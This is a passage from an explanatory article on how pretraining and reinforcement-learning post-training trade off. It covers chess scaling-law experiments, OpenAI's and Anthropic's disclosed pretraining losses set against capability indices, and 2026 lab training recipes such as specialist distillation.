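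Other choices mainly changed how quickly training approached its ceiling. With continuous generation, the processors that write attempts don't wait for those that update the model, and training reached a similar ceiling with less compute. How the loss was averaged and the advantages were scaled mattered less. But which choices affect the ceiling depends partly on the rest of the recipe. In the team's final recipe, going back to DAPO's clipping or to the less precise final layer hardly changed the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model, because the other improvements made up for it.

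A short trial can select the wrong recipe: small batches looked better at first and then fell behind. Similarly, when RL fails to teach a model something in a few hundred steps, the recipe may be the limit rather than the base model.

Scout also had a much higher ceiling than the smaller model, and it passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. This supports the idea that a stronger base model makes RL more productive, but the two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from pretraining. The formula assumes a fixed base model.

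### A law that joins the two stages

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, by a team led from New York University and Columbia, varies pretraining and RL together. Shen, Li and colleagues used chess, where small models can learn something useful and a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 81.

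In the second stage, SFT taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. A pretrained model with 200 million parameters generated these continuations, and a chess engine picked the best one as the answer. In the third stage, RL gave the models puzzles with a single correct line of play and a reward of 1 only if every move was right. The team ran RL on 36 pretrained checkpoints of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

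They found that, over the range they tested, the success rate rose by a roughly constant amount each time RL compute increased tenfold:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20).

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the RL compute in arithmetic operations. The first term is the success rate after 10²⁰ operations of RL, and the second adjusts it for more or less RL. For puzzles of medium difficulty, the fit gives

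f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 e^(−12.85 L).

The team also fitted a curve to the scores before RL. Together the two formulas give:

| Pretraining loss | Success rate before RL | After 10²⁰ operations of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% |

Models with lower pretraining loss start RL at a higher level and also gain more from the same amount of it. Zhang and colleagues found smaller gains once pretraining covered a task heavily, but these chess models were still far from solving most of the puzzles. The rank correlation between loss and performance after RL was 0.93 in magnitude at the smallest amount of RL compute and 0.99 after a lot of RL. All the models had learned from the same kind of data, which is when loss should predict performance best.

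The slope g, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, also grew with pretraining. Ten times as many pretraining tokens raised it by 1.6 to 1.9 points, while ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. These ranges come from refitting the law with one model size left out at a time. So data mattered more than model size for the speed of improvement.

The law is a better guide to which model will score highest than to how much another week of RL will add. For a run left out of the fit, the typical error was about 2 points, or 1 point if the team supplied the measured pretraining loss. When they left out all the runs with the largest model, the error was nearly 5 points. Within a typical run, the version that had to predict the pretraining loss did worse than a flat line at that run's average score. The team points out that some runs were nearly flat anyway,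 which makes this comparison harsh.

### Dividing one budget

To see how the law leads to an allocation, take a model with 203 million parameters and a total budget of 10¹⁹ operations. The costs per token are the same as above, and the small fixed cost of SFT can be left out. Suppose that the loss is 0.50 when three quarters of the budget goes to pretraining, that 0.03 of this loss is due to limited data, and that g is 4 points. These three values are illustrative. The team's fit for chess has the data part of the loss shrinking in proportion to T^(−0.679), which gives:

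| Share for RL | Pretraining tokens | Loss | f(L) | Adjustment for RL compute | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8 billion | 0.496 | 25.4% | −9.2 points | 16.2% |
| 25% | 6.2 billion | 0.500 | 24.2% | −6.4 points | 17.8% |
| 50% | 4.1 billion | 0.510 | 21.8% | −5.2 points | 16.6% |

Raising the RL share from 5% to 25% loses 1.2 points from the higher loss and gains 2.8 from the additional RL. Raising it further to 50% loses more than it gains. The best share in this example is about 24%, but the differences are small. Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted reward changes little near the best allocation.

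With ten times the budget for the same model, the best RL share in the example rises to about 47%. Each doubling of pretraining data removes a fixed fraction of the remaining data part of the loss, so it helps less than the last, whereas each doubling of RL compute adds the same number of points as long as the logarithmic law holds. RL should therefore get a larger share as the budget grows.

In the real runs, too, the best RL share for the 20-million-parameter model rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A developer with a larger budget would normally also train a larger model, which makes additional pretraining useful again. When the team let the model grow with the budget, the predicted best share rose more slowly, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. These shares are far above the 3.75% of pretraining compute that Khatri and colleagues give for R1-Zero's RL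 run.

All of these shares are for pass@1. At pass@16, RL helped the smallest model but left the larger ones almost unchanged or slightly worse, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. A developer who wants a single reliable answer should therefore give RL a larger share of compute than one who can generate many answers and check them.

### Easy and hard puzzles

Chess also let the team see how RL changed the probability of each legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. Two opposite changes were more common on hard puzzles. In some cases, a correct move with a probability below 5% rose into the top three. In others, the correct move stayed outside the top three while the model's most likely wrong move became even more likely. The second change helps explain why pass@16 hardly improved.

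The team describes the promoted moves as nearly absent before RL, but a 5% threshold is high for that description. A move with a probability of 3% has about a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so promoting it would count as sharpening under the usual definition. Some of the moves may have been much rarer, but the summary categories don't separate the two cases.

The measurements count against the simplest version of the sharpening view, in which RL raises all of the model's probabilities to the same power, as power sampling does. The best single power rose from 1.05 to 1.35 during RL, so the model became sharper on average. But applying that power to the SFT model accounted for only 17% of the difference between it and the RL model. This analysis covers one model with 50 million parameters. RL also made the models consider more alternative moves without looking further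 ahead, and they still rarely found long winning lines.

### Where the law stops working

A success rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't rise by a constant amount with every tenfold increase in compute. A model at 90% that gains 5 points each time would reach 100% after two such increases and 105% after three. The straight line is an approximation to the middle of the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted. The slope of that curve is

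B ln(10) × (R − R₀)(A − R) / (A − R₀)

per tenfold increase in compute, which is zero at the start and at the ceiling and largest halfway between. On the easiest puzzles, where the stronger chess models were close to their ceiling, their measured slopes were indeed low.

Another possible explanation for why longer pretraining makes RL faster is that it raises the ceiling RL can eventually reach. In the formula, the slope halfway up the curve is proportional to A − R₀, the total gain available, so a model with a higher ceiling would improve faster at that point even if it got through its learning curve at the same pace. The 20-million-parameter models, the only ones with enough RL to estimate a ceiling, had ceilings from 12% to 47%, and those with a lower pretraining loss generally had higher ceilings.

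The line and the curve are hard to tell apart in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both to RL runs of language models, and both matched the data almost perfectly. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used in the fit, while those for programming and planning varied more. Doubling the compute is less than a third of the way to a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so neither formula can reliably predict where a much longer run would end.

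Chess lacks much of what makes language models difficult to study. The models need no knowledge of the world, each puzzle has one accepted solution, and answers can be checked exactly. The pretraining data is all chess games, so every token is relevant to the RL task, whereas most web text has little to do with competition mathematics. Every model was trained on the same SFT data, and the smaller models learned from reasoning that a larger one had generated. The SFT stage can matter a lot. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on chess and found that SFT on best moves alone led to strong play after RL, but the model's reasoning didn't match the move it chose. SFT on sequences of several moves led to similar strength, more stable RL and reasoning that matched the chosen move.

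Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern across 14 checkpoints of the mathematical language model described earlier. But they used only one model size and did not work out how best to divide compute, so there are no percentages for language models equivalent to those for chess.

The best percentages for language are also likely to differ because adding data reduces loss more slowly than in chess. In the chess fit, ten times as much data removes 79% of the part of the loss that depends on data. With the exponent of about 0.28 that the Chinchilla study estimated for language, it removes only 48%. More pretraining on text would therefore remain useful for longer, and the best share of compute for RL would rise more slowly with the budget than it does in chess, unless the gains from RL also differ.

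## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures show

The experiments so far used models much smaller than the ones leading companies sell, so they can't show whether RL makes up for a weaker base model in the strongest models. Most of the public evidence on this question comes from two disclosures. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic responded with its own figures on 4 December.

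### What the companies measured

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported in *Perplexity and Intelligence* how well the company's base models predict a fixed sample of its own code. Private code makes a good test because the models can't have memorised it from the web. OpenAI's researchers had used it this way before, and notes titled *GPT 4.5* quote one of them: "we joke that a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single store that holds all of a company's code.

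The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-4o, with a loss of 0.904, typically gave the token that came next a probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 gives it about 47%. The difference compounds with each token, so GPT-6.2 gives the exact text of a 100-token passage a probability about 1.6 million times as high as GPT-4o did.

Pachocki argues that the other methods for building AI systems are mostly "harnessing" what this prediction training supplies. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. This is close to the sharpening view, applied to the largest models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity,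 which supports this view. But researchers matched abilities to loss levels only afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's loss curve and scores on AECI, the company's internal capability index. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that loss doesn't depend on RL.

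AECI is Anthropic's version of an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, and both rest on item response theory, a standard way of combining tests of different difficulty. In its common two-parameter form, the predicted chance that model i answers question j correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−a_j (θ_i − b_j))),

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty and a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A gain of ten points therefore changes the odds of success on a given question by the same factor wherever on the scale it occurs. It doesn't mean ten percentage points on any test.

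Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, few results link the internal and public data, so the two indices aren't directly comparable. They do roughly agree on OpenAI's o1 and o3, which score 142.7 and 147.1 on Epoch AI's public index and 142.5 and 149 on AECI. The public scores have 90% intervals of one to two points on either side, so gaps of two or three points may not mean much.

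### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's case against relying on loss alone uses seven models from 2024 and 2025. These are the figures from the fullest account of Kaplan's charts, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet:

| Model | Pretraining loss (own company's code) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
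| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 are 15.5 points apart at the same loss, and o3 is 22 points above GPT-4o at almost the same loss. According to Epoch AI's public index, the best models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year. At that pace, a 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years.

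The companies measure the loss before RL, so the equal figures indicate that the base models predict code equally well. They don't measure how RL changes a model's predictions. Most of the difference between the models arose after pretraining, and Kaplan and Lorica both attribute it to RL.

RL probably accounts for most of the gain, but the figures can't isolate its effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that within a few months companies began using more RL, having models write out their reasoning, and using more computing for each answer. These changes are hard to separate even in principle, because RL largely teaches a model to make good use of a long answer. o3's score of 149 reflects both its training and the ample room it had to reason, while GPT-4o, which mostly answers straight away, scored 127.

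Two models with equal loss may not be equally good bases for RL, either, because their coverage can be very different, as in the earlier example of models A and B. OpenAI could have mid-trained o1's base on worked reasoning, which might hardly affect its predictions of company code but could prepare it much better for RL. Mid-training had a similar effect on small Llama models. If it had that effect on o1's base too, part of the 15.5 points came from next-token training whose effect the loss figure didn't reflect.

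Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet differ by only 2.9 points, too little to draw a conclusion from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model to offer extended reasoning before an answer, gained 7.6 points over 3.6 Sonnet, also without a change in loss. Anthropic saw the same kind of gain as OpenAI with its own data and methods, so the OpenAI figures are unlikely to be peculiar to one base model.

### A stronger base that lost

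o3 and GPT-4.5 come closest to a test of whether RL can make up for a weaker base. GPT-4.5 had the better base by 0.026, yet o3 scored 12 points higher. So a model with a weaker base and a lot of RL can beat one with a stronger base and little reasoning training. GPT-4.5 was a very large model that OpenAI didn't train to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI afterwards concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

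The comparison leaves one combination empty:

| Base | Little reasoning RL | RL on the scale of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | 127 (GPT-4o) | 149 (o3) |
| Loss of 0.876 | 137 (GPT-4.5) | not published |

If the two improvements added up, GPT-4.5's base with o3's RL would score about 159. A score near 149 would mean that enough RL makes the better base redundant, while a score well above 159 would mean that RL improves a stronger base more, as it did in the chess experiments. The published figures are compatible with all three outcomes, so o3's lead over GPT-4.5 doesn't show that pretraining had stopped mattering. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, a much later model, has a loss similar to GPT-4.5's. That comparison doesn't settle which outcome is right, because GPT-5.5's post-training is also newer than o3's.

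A given drop in loss evidently doesn't add a fixed number of points, so the loss figures are not a sound basis for predicting how much RL would replace a given amount of pretraining. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, o3's 22-point gain would be equivalent to a drop in loss of about 0.06. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141, which at the same rate should have added 50 points even with no progress in RL, but the score rose by only 27, to 176.4.

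### The 2026 models, including unreleased ones

Kaplan chose the seven models to show where loss fails, and most of them date from the period when the two companies were introducing large-scale reasoning training. Anthropic's 2026 models look different:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
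| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Among the seven Anthropic models, those with lower loss nearly always have a higher AECI. The correlation is −0.95, compared with close to zero across the four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. This is probably because all of Anthropic's 2026 models have been through heavy RL, so differences between the base models show up in the final scores. But the correlation overstates how much the base models matter, because Anthropic was also improving its post-training during the same months, and anything that improved steadily through 2026 would correlate with AECI.

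The exceptions also suggest that post-training was still adding a lot. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, though its loss was only 0.002 lower. The August model scored below Opus 5.5 despite having a better base model, and 3.6 points below Fable 5.2 at almost the same loss. It may have had less post-training by then.

Kaplan says the November model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally. It scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, a larger gain than the one from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, and its loss is 0.012 lower. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November, with a loss of 0.732 compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic has no score for it. Even the scores of released models favour Anthropic somewhat, because it tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public one.

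### Why the two scales don't match

Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. These figures don't show which model predicts better, because each company tests on its own code, and some code is far more repetitive, and so easier to predict, than other code.

Loss per token also depends on the size of the tokens. Suppose two models give a file the same probability, with a negative logarithm of 900. The model that splits the file into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while the one that splits it into 1,250 shorter tokens has a loss of 0.72, even though both predict the file equally well.

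oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that for this reason readers can compare only the slopes of the two curves. Even that is generous. Shorter tokens shrink the slope by the same factor as the loss, so the safest comparison is of when each curve bends and by what proportion its slope changes.

OpenAI's own series may have a similar problem. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a switch to a new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, an uncorrected curve would hide some of the progress between those two models. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 would be unaffected. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

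Small differences in loss also call for caution because the measured loss depends on how the developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining and on whether the test text is formatted like the training data. According to Kaplan, such choices can raise the loss without making the final model weaker. A gap of 0.002, like the one between GPT-4o and o3, could easily come from these choices.

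### Seven times faster since February

OpenAI's loss curve has recently become much steeper. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted the curve with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the decline of the nine months after February would have taken more than five years.

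The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The earlier slope is so close to zero that small changes to it change the factor a lot. With the later slope unchanged, an earlier decline of 0.032 a year would make the factor 4.9, and a decline of 0.016 would make it 9.8. Also, only a few of the 13 models came out after the break.

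Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's sped up in early 2026 the way the loss did. Three METR researchers offered an explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well their base models predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, and models can write as much as they need on both indices. A company can therefore raise its scores by improving one of these abilities for a while and the other later, and OpenAI's balance between them has changed over time.

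This explanation fits the figures well. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat while o1 and o3 made their large gains, and it fell steeply later. It would be quite a coincidence if one source of progress slowed just as the other sped up, unless OpenAI moved people and computing from the first to the second. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a note that went through less review than its reports.

The steep decline could also come from a backlog of pretraining improvements. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall rapidly with GPT-5.3. If OpenAI put off pretraining work while it concentrated on reasoning, several years of better data and methods could have reached its base models within months. Averaged over the two and a half years from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the decline is about 0.057 a year, well below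 the recent rate. If a backlog explains the recent rate, the curve should flatten again once OpenAI has used it up. The curve hadn't flattened by November, when the unreleased model's loss was already 0.029 below GPT-6.2's.

Anthropic's curve somewhat supports the backlog explanation. Its loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. It then fell about twice as fast, to 0.225 in November. Nearly half of that second drop came between Fable 5.2 and the unreleased November model, which has not yet gone through the delay that released models go through. METR also finds the acceleration less clear at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

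Larger training runs are unlikely to explain Anthropic's recent progress. Co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Kaplan says better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability in recent years. It is unclear whether larger runs explain OpenAI's progress. Raschka would like to see the same curve plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the decline came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

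### One break for each company

The capability scores did accelerate, but earlier. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. On its public index, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the rest. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make RL easy to apply. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This pattern would be expected if RL caused the speed-up, although Epoch AI cautions that it had little data on the fourth measure from before reasoning models.

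In late 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at the companies separately. The slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's trend didn't change until late 2025, when its slope also doubled. Each company's progress sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice and reaching four times its old pace. Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with its research. nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't be the same effect OpenAI had seen a year earlier, with large-scale RL arriving later at Anthropic.

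This was a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had used access to internal information to examine Anthropic's break. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The loss figures only partly fit nostalgebraist's account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 7.6-point gain came in early 2025, so Anthropic got some of the benefit of reasoning training before the break, though that RL run may have been small. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, so better base models could also explain the acceleration.

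dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried several other trend lines on METR's graph. One combined a single jump at the first Mythos model with a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, and it matched the data quite well. dprkay also considers that the break might be noise, since the error bars are wide.

### How far RL can replace a better base

These figures show that companies can add a lot of capability without lowering the loss, as OpenAI did for a long time. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

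Some of that progress may be hard to repeat. A company that has used little compute for RL can increase that amount much faster than its total compute grows. R1-Zero's RL run used about 4% as much compute as its pretraining. Raising that to 100% would be a more than 25-fold increase, which a company can make only once. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total, unless the company takes compute from pretraining. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about the same gain, as in the chess experiments, progress at a fixed loss should then slow down. dprkay suspects that RL's share of training compute is already so high that it may be impossible to double again.

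The published scores show no slowdown of this kind. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models is straight, and o3's public score is about as far above o1's as that line would predict. There could still be a limit beyond the range that companies have tried. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been improving their base models again since early 2026, which would hide such a limit.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say it is unclear to what extent further post-training needs better base models. They think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training to produce an AI researcher better than any human. This is their judgment, and the loss figures neither support nor contradict it, because the figures show what companies did with each base model, not the most that could have been done with it.

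Pachocki's claim that RL mostly harnesses what pretraining supplies is also unresolved for these models. o3's lead over GPT-4o would look the same whether RL made existing abilities reliable or taught the model new combinations of them. To distinguish the two, OpenAI would have to publish pass@k at large k for both models' bases. To measure how much RL can substitute for pretraining, a company would have to run the same RL on several large bases with different losses, increasing the compute until each run levelled off. The chess team did this with models of up to 680 million parameters, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an equivalent experiment on its own models.

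## How labs divide the work between pretraining and post-training

A company that trains its own base models has to decide how closely to connect pretraining with RL. In the simplest arrangement, the pretraining team finishes a base model and hands it to the post-training team. DeepSeek built R1 this way, starting RL from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it also used for an ordinary chat model. It also post-trained six models that Alibaba and Meta had pretrained without its input. A fixed base makes RL methods easy to compare, but the post-training team has to accept whatever the base lacks. The open recipes of 2026 connect the two stages more closely.

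### Testing and preparing a base for what follows

A team can try out the later training stages before it commits to a base model. For example, Wang and colleagues ran RL from several Llama mid-training checkpoints and found a difference that ordinary tests of the base model had missed.

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, chose its model's design with a trial that used SFT instead of RL and so took less compute. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which most layers use only a short window of recent tokens, which saves memory. To choose the window's length, the team trained test models with 32 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, extended them to longer texts and then fine-tuned them. Windows of 128 and 512 tokens did about equally well on general benchmarks, but the shorter window did better on two other tests. It led by 51% to 39% on finding information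 in a long text after the extension, and by 34% to 20% on the other test after fine-tuning. By the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter and token, each test model took about 2% as much compute as pretraining the final model.

The two teams' plans overlap most in mid-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes mid-training as preparation for RL and gives 100 to 500 billion tokens as typical. Xiaomi used 4 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek added agent data at this stage to improve the model's programming. DeepSeek therefore had to decide, long before RL began, which agent skills the model would need.

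Labs can also feed the results of RL back into earlier stages. For R1, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct solutions from a checkpoint that had been through RL, added 200,000 other examples, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. Labs' use of such outputs to pretrain the next model is harder to document. About 5% of MiMo's mid-training data, or some 200 billion tokens, was synthetic reasoning. An RL-trained model is the obvious source, but Xiaomi doesn't name one in its account of pretraining. The clearest case is the mid-training of Llama on solutions written partly by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but that was a research project using another company's base model.

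Labs that feed model outputs back into training can still exclude other machine-written text. DeepSeek filtered automatically generated pages out of its web data because training on too much of such text can degrade a model.

### Two open recipes of 2026

MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek's V4-Pro are both mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their recipes are similar in outline:

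| | MiMo-V2-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 309 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 15 billion | 49 billion |
| Tokens before post-training | 27 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Longest text it can handle | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Estimated operations before post-training | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Post-training | SFT, specialist models, distillation into one | Specialist models, distillation into one |

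The estimates of operations again use 6 per token and active parameter, and leave out the additional cost of long texts.

Xiaomi trained MiMo on 22 trillion tokens of general text, then on 4 trillion tokens of mid-training data with more code, and finally on 1 trillion tokens that included more long documents. DeepSeek started with passages of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in steps to a million.

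DeepSeek then trained a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, programming, agent work and following instructions. Each specialist had SFT on examples from its area, followed by RL with GRPO. Where no automatic check existed, the model itself scored the attempts against written criteria, and RL also trained it to be a better judge. For agent tasks, DeepSeek built a system that can run hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments at once. In the last stage, DeepSeek distilled more than ten specialists into a single model.

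DeepSeek applied the same post-training to a smaller model, V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion parameters per token and had nearly the same amount of pretraining data. Comparing the two models gives a rough test of what RL can make up for. Before post-training, Flash scored close to the larger model on grade-school mathematics (91% versus 93%) but far lower on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge (30% versus 55%). After post-training, Flash reached comparable results on reasoning tasks if it could write longer answers, but it remained behind on knowledge and on the most complex agent tasks.

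This fits Raschka's view that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the gap between the base models was already small on several reasoning tests, and Flash needed more compute per answer to close it.

### Why train specialists and then merge them

DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, had a stage of RL on a mixture of tasks. V4 replaced it entirely with distillation, because mixed RL often makes a model worse at some of the tasks. The crossover studies found the same problem on a smaller scale. Xiaomi gives similar reasons, namely uneven abilities and inefficient learning.

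Separate runs also let each specialist have its own settings. DeepSeek trained different specialists for short, long and very long reasoning, each with its own length limit and length penalty. Labs may also separate runs because some tasks take much longer to attempt than others. Lambert shows figures from Microsoft AI for a million rollouts in one day of a production run. The median mathematics or science attempt took 7 minutes, while the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 rounds of interaction. Combining the two in one run is awkward because the quick attempts either wait for the slow ones or dominate the updates.

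The specialists are separate networks, so the lab still needs a way to combine them. It uses on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempt and a teacher scores every token of it. In the usual version, the advantage of token y_t is

A_t = log( π_T(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) / π_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) ),

where π_T is the teacher's probability and π_θ the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.10 and the token becomes more likely. If the student gave 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.05, the advantage is −2.30.

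Unlike RL, distillation gives a training signal even if every attempt fails. It also doesn't need a group of attempts at each problem. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a final distillation stage with only one attempt per problem. Z.ai had trained one model with several kinds of RL in sequence, and each could erode what the model had learned before. Z.ai then used checkpoints from the earlier stages as teachers to restore the lost skills.

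DeepSeek uses a more exact version. Its loss is

Σ w_i KL(π_θ ‖ π_i),

where π_i is specialist i and w_i its weight. Instead of judging only the token that the student happened to choose, it compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and the student gives each 0.5 while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The exact divergence is 0.51. An estimate from one sampled token is either −0.59 or 1.61, which is right on average but very noisy. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable.

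Training a student model only to imitate its teachers does little to make it better than them, so Xiaomi adds a reward for correct results. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) gives the combined advantage for the later MiMo-V2.5 as the distillation term plus the outcome term weighted by α. The teachers for that model could also include a frozen copy of the student, which keeps the student from drifting where the other teachers would pull it toward unfamiliar behavior.

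The approach has spread quickly. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples, and Lambert believes the latest GPT models use it too. The survey notes that developers still have to choose the right teacher for each task and resolve conflicts between teachers. The labs' reasons for switching are plausible, but they would be more convincing with a comparison of mixed RL and specialists at equal compute, including the RL used to train all ten or more teachers.

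Distillation still depends on the base model, because every specialist has to find its first successes by RL from the same base, with whatever coverage that base has. The student learns from the specialists, so it doesn't have to repeat this search.

### RL or distillation for a small model

Distillation had a different role in 2025, mainly passing abilities from a large model to a small one. DeepSeek compared this with RL in its R1 paper. It trained one copy of the Qwen2.5-32B base model with RL for more than 10,000 steps and fine-tuned another, without RL, on the 800,000 examples from R1's own training.

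| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

DeepSeek concluded that distillation was the more economical way to improve small models, but that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more RL. A better RL recipe wouldn't have changed the first conclusion much at the time. DAPO reached 50% on AIME with the same base model as DeepSeek's RL run and about half as many training steps, but this was still far below the distilled model's score.

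The comparison favours distillation because it leaves out the cost of making R1, which required pretraining a model with 671 billion parameters and running RL on it. Ignoring that cost makes sense for a company that already has the large model or can download it, but not for a company that is trying to build the best model.

Newer recipes for small models use both methods. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an agent model small enough to run on a user's device. Its developers started from a distilled base model, then applied SFT, on-policy distillation and finally RL for reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. They went through each SFT data set only about once to keep the model's output varied. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that repeated passes can raise the score before RL but lower the score after RL.

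### OpenAI's old and new bases

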